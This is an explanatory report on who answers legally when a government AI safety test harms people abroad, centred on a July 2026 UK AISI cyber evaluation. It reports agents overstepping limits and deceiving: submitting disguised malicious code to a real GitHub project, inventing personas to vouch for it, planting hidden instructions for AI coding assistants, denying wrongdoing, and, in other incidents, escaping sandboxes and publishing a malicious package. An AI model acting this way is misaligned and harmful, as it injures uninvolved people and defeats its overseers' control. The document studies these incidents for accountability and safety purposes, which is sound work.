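# Who answers when a government's AI safety test harms someone abroad

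## What public AI institutes test and what it means to answer for harm

Public AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Some of their tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems by giving it systems to attack. In July 2026, AI models under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, apparently without causing harm. A later test might harm someone in another country. Civil law, criminal law and the law between states all bear on who would have to answer for that harm, but they do not work well together.

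### Offensive AI tests

In an offensive AI test, testers measure an AI agent's abilities by asking it to attack computer systems. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts over many steps without a person directing each one. In a common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of data (the flag) in a target computer, and the agent succeeds if it retrieves the flag. AISI explained in its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it used this format extensively because the tasks can cover many skills and levels of difficulty and a program can score them. More demanding tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated target network where an agent may have to get through several stages of an attack by itself. AISI reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete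 one of its multi-step simulated attacks. It also found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months.

Companies test their own models, but AISI argued in 2024 that an outside tester can check a company's claims without sharing its conflicts of interest, and that repeated testing shows a government what is coming. It also gave a reason for the tester to be a state body. Working out how a model could contribute to a serious attack often takes highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which governments hold and companies mostly do not. Defenders can also use the results to plan. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore have roughly that long before an ability seen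 in a company's restricted model becomes widely available.

Two settings make these tests risky, and testers use both because they want to measure the most a model could do for a determined attacker. The first is running the model without cyber classifiers, the filters that developers normally include to detect and block help with hacking. With the filters on, a test partly measures the filters, and a low score means little if an attacker could remove them. AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers, can have them switched off, and Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes running without such safeguards as standard in cybersecurity evaluations. The second setting is internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents needed to download tools, and the institute wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker, who would be online.

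The case for open internet access is weaker than the case for turning off a model's filters. A tester has to turn the filters off to measure what the model does without them, but can let an agent fetch tools online while blocking most other traffic. By the time AISI published its report, it was using fine-grained controls of that kind in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier generations of models, and there was some evidence for that view. In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But on 21 July 2026 AISI published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it has since conceded that it did not revisit its judgment about internet access quickly enough. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted from AISI's technical report that the institute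 had also not told the agents what they must not do online.

### The institutes and their network

Britain set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was also once called the AI Safety Institute. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as recent in October. The change fits an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. American agencies now write "SI" where others write "AI". According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's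 mandate includes leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cybersecurity capabilities. France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and Canada, Singapore and Australia each have an AI safety institute. All of these belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other members as the European Union, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. Britain coordinates the network, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025.

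Some of the testing is international. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise on testing agents, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that covered cybersecurity among other subjects. In July 2026 AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If an agent in a shared exercise had damaged something, the victim would first have had to work out whose test it was. The rules for a test can also be hard to find. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models in August 2026. The White House had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models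 remains hidden* (2026).

### Consent, attack and accident

Plenty of hacking is harmless and lawful because the target has agreed to it. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs simulated attacks, known as red-team engagements, for organisations that want them. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reported on two. In July 2026 AISI described using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Consent makes the access authorised, and a contract can set out in advance who pays if something breaks. But consent covers only the systems of whoever gave it, so a penetration test that spills over into a supplier's network is no longer authorised.

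In deliberate state hacking, by contrast, a government picks a target and means to spy on it or damage it. The harm may still go further than planned. The NotPetya malware of June 2017, which Britain and the United States attributed to the Russian military, struck Ukraine first and then spread to companies across the world. Some of those companies may have been unintended victims, but someone had still ordered an attack on a chosen target.

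When a test reaches outsiders by accident, no official has chosen the victim or wanted any real system attacked. American agencies now have a term that covers many of these cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency, defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

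The word "accident" needs some care here, because the testers asked for an attack but did not choose the target. The agent can also reach that target in quite different ways. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. At AISI, the connection was open because the institute had decided that it should be. Since this was a considered decision rather than a mistake in carrying out a plan, a court or a parliamentary committee can ask whether the institute weighed it sensibly.

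This report covers cases in which a government's AI safety test accidentally harms a foreign party, meaning a person or organisation outside the testing state that did not agree to take part.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and events. Lawyers divide it into the powers to make law, try cases and enforce the law, and a state may have one of these in a given matter without the others. The case of Gary McKinnon involved all three. American prosecutors accused him of breaking into 97 US military and NASA computers from London in 2001 and 2002.

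Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make laws that cover the conduct. The US Congress had used this power to pass the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applied to intrusions into American government computers even if the intruder never left Britain. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of a state's courts to hear a case. A federal grand jury in Virginia indicted McKinnon in 2002, and the federal court there could have tried the charges.

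Jurisdiction to enforce is a state's power to compel by arresting people, searching premises or seizing property, and it generally stops at the border. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. So American officers could not arrest McKinnon in London, and the United States had to ask Britain to extradite him. McKinnon lost an appeal in the House of Lords in 2008, but in 2012 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, refused to extradite him because of the risk of suicide, and no court in either country ever tried him.

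Much the same would hold for a testing institute. If an agent run from London wiped a server in Virginia, American law might cover the act and an American court might be able to hear the case, but the testers, many of the records and most of the money would be in Britain. When the defendant is a government, sovereign immunity is a further obstacle. Under this rule, one state's courts generally may not try another state or seize its property.

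### Four ways of answering for harm

Answering for harm can mean several things. The most obvious is compensation, which is money paid to the victim under a court order or a settlement. The victim starts the process and normally has to show that the defendant did something legally wrong and that this caused a loss. Carelessness often counts as a legal wrong, so this route suits accidents. A government can also make an ex gratia payment, which is a payment without admitting liability, and the victim may then never learn whether they had a valid legal claim.

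Public prosecutors usually pursue criminal punishment, which aims to condemn and deter more than to repair. The defendant must be a human being or an organisation that the law treats as a person, so the agent itself cannot stand trial. Computer crime also tends to depend on the defendant's state of mind. For example, the basic offence of unauthorised access under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the person meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Testers who expected their agent to stay on the cyber range do not easily fit that description, however careless they were.

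Under the law of state responsibility, the victim's state makes the claim against the testing state. It has to show that the conduct counts in law as the testing state's own (attribution) and that the conduct broke an obligation under international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out these conditions in articles it adopted in 2001. The articles also set out the forms that reparation can take: restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as a formal apology. The victim does not control the claim, and a government that values its intelligence ties with the testing state may prefer not to make it.

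The last way to answer for harm is political or administrative correction, in which ministers, legislators, auditors or the institute's own managers find out what went wrong and change it. This requires no lawsuit or proof of loss and can be quick. After the July incident, AISI worked with GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left behind. It also contacted others affected and began adding network controls and live monitoring to its tests. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly, but all of their recommended practices are voluntary. Foreign parties are at a disadvantage because ministers answer to a legislature and voters at home, and people abroad have no vote there or representative to complain to.

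Each of these routes has its own conditions, so a body can be answerable through one but not another. In July 2013, three British army reservists died after a special forces selection march in the Brecon Beacons, in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, found failings by the Ministry of Defence serious enough to prosecute, but it cannot prosecute the Crown, which includes government ministries. In 2016 it instead issued a Crown censure, which carries no penalty but formally records that the ministry would otherwise have faced prosecution. The immunity did not bar a civil claim for negligence or protect individuals. Military prosecutors charged two soldiers, whom a court martial cleared. When the victim is from another country, it also matters where the claim is brought, because a ministry that has to defend a negligence claim in a London court may be immune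 from the same claim in the courts of the victim's own country.

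## Establishing what happened in July 2026

Anyone who wants redress for a test that went wrong must first establish what the agents did, whom they affected and what the testers knew beforehand. Most of the evidence about the July incident comes from AISI, which is also the body a victim would want to hold responsible. AISI published a summary and a longer technical report on 4 August 2026. On 23 October it published a study of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic published its own study the same day.

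### The test and the attack

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation, accounted for 43 of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in one sustained effort.

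That agent ran for 34.5 hours, according to *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the software security company Socket. While trying to get into the simulated network, the agent searched the public internet for words connected with the network. Coincidental matches led it to two software developers who had nothing to do with the test, and to a real project on GitHub. It wrongly concluded that a computer inside the range would install the project's next update. It then submitted a change to the project that looked like a repair but contained hidden malicious code. To get the change approved, it invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the developers under false names. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

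Reuters (2026) identified the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir had been looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent denied that the code was malicious, then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to support its denial. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt himself. He rechecked the code using Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, then rejected the code. AISI gave the maintainer most of the credit in its summary, but according to Reuters, Demir spotted the code first.

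On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code, stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the first unsanctioned actions had taken place on 25 July, three days before the alert. The agent had also argued with Demir, a stranger who publicly challenged the attack, before AISI shut it down.

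AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* lists the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI among the others AISI contacted. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but its agents affected real systems. When Demir tested the malicious code in a container (an isolated environment on a computer), the agent briefly gained control inside it but obtained no passwords or other credentials. Gooding reported that in another run an agent's code executed in at least 53 containers operated by GitHub, with no sign that it got further. The main agent also sent five file transfers under invented names, two of them with malicious contents, and AISI could not establish whether anyone had opened them. A prosecutor might ask whether someone had gained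 unauthorised access to a computer, but a person seeking compensation would have little loss to claim for.

### Where the affected people were

Demir is the only affected individual whom Reuters placed in a particular country. Reuters could not reach the maintainer and gave no location. TechSpot reported that the agent signed one message in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer, but a Danish speaker does not necessarily live in Denmark. The engineer in Germany did not exist. AISI's technical report replaced names with labels, so Demir appeared as "PERSON_C". GitHub belongs to Microsoft, an American company, but that does not establish where the 53 containers were running.

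A claimant would have to fill these gaps, because courts often ask where the damage happened and governments ask about the victim's nationality, and the answers can point to different countries. Reuters described Demir as a native of Turkey. If he had lost data in Texas, an American court might have been the obvious place to sue. But if he held only Turkish citizenship, Turkey would normally be the state entitled to take up his claim against Britain.

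### The facts a claimant would need

A negligence claim would depend heavily on what AISI told its agents. It gave them a challenge to solve and a list of off-limits systems. The list could not have protected the two developers, since AISI had no reason to expect an agent to come across them. A general instruction to leave outsiders alone might have, but AISI gave none. AISI said it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

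AISI also made a mistake in the instructions it did give. According to SC Media, agents on the new, harder range received the prompt for the old one. Gooding reported that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this prompt put the intended way into the network out of bounds, so the agents could not complete the task within their limits. A claimant would probably press this point hard, because nobody chose to send the wrong prompt, whereas AISI can defend the open internet connection as a judgement about how to run a realistic test. AISI's best reply is that the error does not fully explain what happened, because in some runs agents with the right instructions also went outside the test.

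The claimant would then need to show that AISI could have foreseen the danger. AISI published a post on cheating in its cyber evaluations on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that OpenAI disclosed its own security incident on 21 July as well. Anthropic had also reported reckless behaviour by an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which had searched a computer for users' credentials.

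None of these warnings described exactly what happened in AISI's test. A model that cheats in an exercise will not necessarily deceive strangers, and AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters had attacked real targets. A judge would have to decide which view was reasonable in July, before most of the evidence about these models came out. AISI's admission that it was slow to reconsider internet access would probably help a claimant more than the post on cheating, because it concerns the precaution that would have prevented the attack.

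The incident left plenty of records. AISI reviewed 212,840 messages from the 122 runs. iTnews reported that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. A claimant would want the results of that search, since an earlier incident missed at the time could show that AISI's monitoring was already inadequate.

A foreign victim cannot get most of these records. AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers at each organisation analyse the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review. A victim might have only the traces on their own computer and whatever remained on GitHub. AISI and GitHub removed material the agents had left there, which protected other users but also took evidence out of public view. Reuters confirmed Demir's account from archived GitHub messages and emails written at the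 time. Anyone in a similar position would do well to save copies early and ask both organisations to preserve their records.

### What the agent appeared to believe

In August AISI could not tell how far the agent had understood that it was acting against real people. The agent's written reasoning contained evidence for and against this. In one passage that iTnews quoted, the agent concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but kept treating the two developers as part of the exercise.

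AISI's researchers investigated this in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some trials they let Mythos 5 carry on with the task, and in others they asked it direct questions about the maintainer. Another program simulated the internet, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

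With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in three of 25 trials.

The researchers also examined the reasons the model gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file in the project containing instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. Elsewhere it argued that a properly designed test would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be real. This assumes that the attack was part of the test, which was the point in doubt. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which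 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and so allowed the task to continue. They called this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training that rewards finishing tasks had encouraged it.

This evidence is limited because Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on what the model wrote about its own reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. The agent's original summary also described real people as "personas", which could mislead the agent each time it resumed work, and the researchers replaced this with more neutral wording before testing. Their trials therefore show how Mythos 5 behaved with better information than the agent had in July.

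In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets in the company's own tests because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it revised that explanation in September, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also regretted having made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) then examined the British case and counted nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the behaviour involved both overreach and dishonesty, and that Anthropic described it as severe.

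In a negligence claim, a court might well ask whether a clear instruction would have prevented the harm. AISI's researchers emphasised the three trials in which Mythos 5 attacked despite being told not to, but a claimant would emphasise the other 22, in which it did not attack, because without the instruction it had continued every time. The comparison is imperfect because these trials put the instruction in a summary midway through, whereas testers usually put it in the prompt at the start. It is still some evidence that AISI could have greatly reduced the risk by adding a short instruction.

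After the October study, an institute that repeated the test, giving Mythos 5 open internet access and no clear limits, would find it very hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, although its reasoning usually described the results it was receiving as fabricated. Newer Anthropic models did so rarely or never, but they were more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, so they might act differently in a real incident.

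### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to contain their agents, but AISI had not. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in their sandbox, the isolated environment they were running in, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models got online during misconfigured tests that an outside partner had built.

Anthropic learned of its incidents by searching old records. It found three in July 2026 after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth, from January, in which a model had broken into someone else's systems. The company found that one about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. AISI's general monitoring detected the July activity within three days, although monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner.

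A delay of months can leave a victim not knowing whom to blame. It also makes evidence harder to find, because many organisations keep network records for only a limited time. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The AISI agent was attempting something similar when Demir and the maintainer stopped it.

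### A working example

The July incident is a poor test of the law on compensation because nobody is known to have suffered a significant loss. The following hypothetical version, called the working example from here on, includes such a loss.

Suppose that Demir never sees the malicious code and the maintainer accepts it. The maintainer releases an update, and a firm in Texas and a freelance programmer in Germany install it before AISI notices anything. The code destroys files on their computers and leaves some of the machines beyond repair. The harm to these foreign users is accidental. AISI ran the test from Britain with the same instructions, internet access and monitoring as in July. Both victims can prove that the code caused the following losses.

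| Victim | Data, work and business | Hardware | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texas firm | $240,000 | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| German freelancer | €38,000 | €2,000 | €40,000 |

The table separates hardware from the other losses because some legal rules cover damage to physical property more readily than lost data or income. Hardware is a small part of both victims' losses, so a rule limited to physical damage would leave them with little. A lawsuit abroad could also easily cost more than €40,000, which is a practical difficulty for the freelancer but perhaps not for the firm.

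The harm in the example is more serious than any the real project was likely to cause. In its answers to AISI's researchers, Mythos 5 described the project as a tiny hobby repository with two or three downloads of each release. But the agent chose it because of a coincidence, and a different one could have led to software with thousands of users. AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

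In a reversed version of the example, also hypothetical, the American centre at NIST runs the test from the United States and its agent harms a British firm. The British firm suffers the same kinds and amount of loss as the Texas firm. Comparing the two versions shows whether a British victim of an American test would fare better than an American victim of a British one.

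## Identifying the responsible body and its overseers

A victim who has established that AISI ran the test still has to work out who answers for AISI. They can start with its charter, meaning the statute, order, ministerial statement or terms of reference that creates an institute and sets its powers. They can first check whether the institute has legal personality, which would let it own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. If it has none, a claim about its work is a claim against the government or agency it belongs to. The charter should also show which minister or agency head answers for the institute and what work it may do. The victim can also look for anything that authorises staff to act against other people's computers, since a government might use that as a defence.

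### AISI's charter

AISI has no statutory basis. The government set it up in November 2023 with a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which said the institute was not a regulator. The closest thing to a current charter dates from 24 February 2025, ten days after ministers announced the institute's present name. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons committee that scrutinised the technology department, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said AISI would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. Kyle also instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle described the tests as scientific research that Britain would share with its allies. AISI similarly describes its purpose as equipping governments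 with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

AISI is part of a government department and therefore of the Crown, so the government would be the defendant in any claim. Kyle did not give AISI its own legal personality, and a minister cannot do so by letter.

Kyle also gave AISI no power over outside computers. Without a statute, AISI depends on the government's common-law powers, under which ministers can do much of what a private person could lawfully do, such as hiring researchers and running experiments. But a private person cannot lawfully break into a stranger's computer, and a minister's approval would not change that. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), royal messengers had searched the writer John Entick's house and taken papers on the orders of a secretary of state. The court held that the secretary had no legal power to order the search, so the messengers were liable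 as trespassers. On the same reasoning, an instruction to test AI models gives AISI no right to enter a freelancer's computer.

### Where AISI sits now

On 22 July 2026, three days before the first unsanctioned action, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work.

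Some sources still placed AISI under DSIT months after it moved to the Cabinet Office. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) did so on 6 August. So did the footer of the web page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI's directors published on 30 November. But a footer that nobody has updated is weak evidence against a formal announcement, and the Cabinet Office has acted as the parent department since the move. On 23 September it published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which included a statement from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. A victim should therefore write to the Cabinet Office and to Narayan.

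Responsibility is less clear inside the centre of government. Burnham set up a new AI Taskforce to drive overall AI strategy and put it in a separate Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Leung advises the taskforce and is also AISI's vice-chair. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article by Dunlop for the Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the new structure for splitting the AI minister's responsibilities between two departments. If a later test went wrong because officials had pressed AISI for quick results, a victim might need to know which office those officials worked for.

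It is also unclear which department was in charge when the agents acted. The Cabinet Office announced on 22 July that AISI "will move", without giving a date, and the unsanctioned actions took place from 25 to 28 July. This uncertainty should not defeat a claim for compensation, because both departments are parts of the Crown. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a claimant who reasonably doubts which department to sue can name the Attorney General instead.

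Political responsibility is easier to lose track of in a reorganisation. AISI made its decision about internet access under DSIT, so ministers who took over in late July can fairly say they inherited it. The committee Kyle wrote to had been scrutinising a department that no longer exists, and the Commons has traditionally used a different committee, on public administration, to scrutinise the Cabinet Office.

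### The American, European and Japanese institutes

The American centre also has no legal personality of its own. Congress created NIST by statute, but the Department of Commerce set up the centre inside NIST by administrative decision. If the working example were reversed and an American test harmed a British firm, the defendant would be the United States.

Formally, the centre answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been acting head of the centre since July, after Chris Fall resigned, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently also been asked to report informally to a White House office. If someone in that office told the centre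 to run a test in a hurry, there might be no formal record of who gave the instruction, and the commerce secretary could say that it came from elsewhere.

The centre has no more authority than AISI to act against outside systems. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency revised in September 2026, lists research, testing, standards and best practice as the focus of its work. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but NIST is neither kind of agency.

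The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers over AI companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision of January 2024 within one of its own directorates-general. The office has no separate legal personality, so a claim would be against the EU. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to give access, and it can fine a provider that refuses. This power covers only the provider, so the Commission could order a company to hand over a model for an offensive AI test but would have no right to let the model into anyone else's computers.

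Japan, by contrast, put its AI Safety Institute inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, in February 2024. The agency reports to the minister of economy, trade and industry but has its own legal personality, so a foreign party could name it as the defendant. This may help a victim who sues in their own country, because courts in some countries give a separate public body less immunity than a state. Laws that Japan passed in 2025 let certain police officers and members of its armed forces disable servers used in serious cyber-attacks, including servers abroad, but did not give the agency this power.

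### Authorised hacking by British intelligence

Parliament has authorised some parts of the British state to break into computers abroad. The main bodies are MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. If AISI's tests came under the same laws, a victim could face a statutory defence but could also turn to several specialised reviewers.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers hacking to obtain communications or other information, which it calls equipment interference. An agency needs a warrant if the hacking would otherwise be a computer crime and has a connection with the British Islands, such as staff carrying it out from there. The head of the agency applies to a secretary of state, who must find the hacking necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the warrant before it takes effect.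 In urgent cases, the commissioner reviews it within three working days instead.

Other operations abroad, such as disabling a server, can fall under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. This section allows a secretary of state to authorise acts that MI6 or GCHQ needs to carry out its functions, and it removes any criminal or civil liability for those acts under British law. It also covers acts done in Britain against equipment believed to be abroad. No judge has to approve the authorisation in advance. The authorisation has no effect on foreign law, so disabling a server in Texas may still be a crime there.

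The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects the agencies' use of both Acts. A commissioner who finds a serious error that caused someone significant harm must tell that person if doing so is in the public interest. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the agencies and can quash warrants and award compensation. In 2016 the tribunal refused to hear human rights claims about surveillance from people outside Britain. But in *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that two men, one living in Florida and the other in Berlin, could bring such claims because British agencies had intercepted and searched communications in Britain. It is less certain that this reasoning would extend to damage to a computer abroad.

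AISI cannot use these powers by itself because it is not an intelligence agency and cannot apply for a warrant. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, but this does not give it GCHQ's legal authority. The strongest argument that AISI could be covered is that section 7 protects "a person" rather than only intelligence officers. GCHQ could in principle obtain an authorisation that covered AISI staff helping with one of its operations. The secretary of state would first have to be satisfied that the operation was necessary for GCHQ's work and that its likely consequences were reasonable. It is hard to see how a minister could have been satisfied of this about an attack on two software developers whom nobody at AISI had heard of. AISI has also consistently described the agents' actions as "unsanctioned", which is hard to reconcile with a minister having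 authorised them.

If GCHQ had deliberately hacked the German freelancer in the working example, a commissioner would inspect the operation and a specialised tribunal could hear a complaint. Because AISI did it by accident, neither would normally be involved, but the freelancer would not have to get past section 7 in an ordinary British court. That is probably the better position for someone who wants compensation.

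### What the oversight bodies can do

An oversight body sits outside the institute and can inspect, question or correct it. Few can order a government to pay a victim, and some will not accept complaints from abroad. The table covers the main British, American and EU bodies.

| Oversight body | Main powers | Access for a foreign party abroad |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons select committee | Can call for witnesses and documents, and make recommendations | Can submit evidence, but committees do not normally take up individual cases |
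| National Audit Office (UK) | Can obtain departmental records and publish findings | Can write in, but has no right to an investigation |
| Parliamentary Ombudsman (UK) | Can investigate and recommend an apology, a change of practice or a payment | Usually excluded by the residence rule |
| UK data protection regulator | Can order changes to the handling of personal data and impose fines | Can complain about the handling of their own data |
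| Inspector general, US Department of Commerce | Can obtain agency records, subpoena documents from others and recommend changes | Can report a problem, but has no right to an investigation |
| European Ombudsman | Can investigate EU institutions and make recommendations | Open only to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in the EU |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Can order changes by EU institutions and fine them | Can complain about the handling of their own data |

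The British ombudsman seems the best fit for the freelancer because it investigates bad administration by government departments, charges nothing and does not require a lawyer, but it may be unable to take the complaint. Section 6(4) of the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967 generally limits complaints to UK residents, with exceptions for things done to a person while they were in the country and for rights or obligations that arose there. The freelancer was in Germany throughout, so only the second exception could help. The freelancer could argue that AISI's duty to take care arose in London, where it designed the test. The ombudsman could reply that there was no right to compensation until the files were destroyed, which happened in Germany.

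Even if the freelancer won that argument, other parts of the Act could block the complaint. It has to go through a member of the House of Commons, and MPs by custom act for their own constituents. The ombudsman cannot normally investigate if the complainant could reasonably go to court instead, although the cost of suing abroad for €40,000 might make that unreasonable. The Act also excludes action that a secretary of state takes or authorises to protect state security, and the government might well describe offensive AI tests that way. A successful complaint would still produce only a recommendation. In December 2024 ministers refused to pay compensation that the ombudsman had recommended for women affected by changes to the state pension age.

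Under EU rules, the European Ombudsman could accept a complaint from the freelancer about an AI Office test but would have to reject one from the Texas firm unless it had a registered office in the EU. The United States has no general federal ombudsman.

Data protection law is more open to foreigners because organisations established in Britain must follow it even when they use the data of people living abroad. The regulator can also fine government departments. In 2021 it fined the Cabinet Office £500,000 for publishing the home addresses of people who had received honours, though it later reduced the fine to £50,000. But it cannot award compensation, so victims have to go to court for that.

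This route would suit some victims of the July incident better than the victims in the working example. AISI reported that an agent researched the maintainers of a software project before trying to deceive them. Information about an identifiable person is personal data, so the maintainers could ask the regulator whether AISI had a lawful reason to collect it. AISI might reply that it never decided to collect anything because the agent acted without instructions. That reply seems weak, because AISI chose to run the agent and connect it to the internet, but the law on who controls data gathered by an agent is unsettled. The route suits the Texas firm less well, because a company has no personal data of its own and most of the firm's loss consists of destroyed files and interrupted business.

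Anyone in the world can also use Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 to ask a department for its records. The Act exempts information that comes from GCHQ or relates to it, which could cover much of the NCSC's advice to AISI.

Committees and auditors are better placed to find out why a test went wrong than to help a particular victim. A Commons committee could ask AISI's directors who approved open internet access and when they last reviewed it. But under government guidance, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, who can decide what they may disclose. The National Audit Office could examine whether AISI managed its tests effectively, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of government policy objectives.

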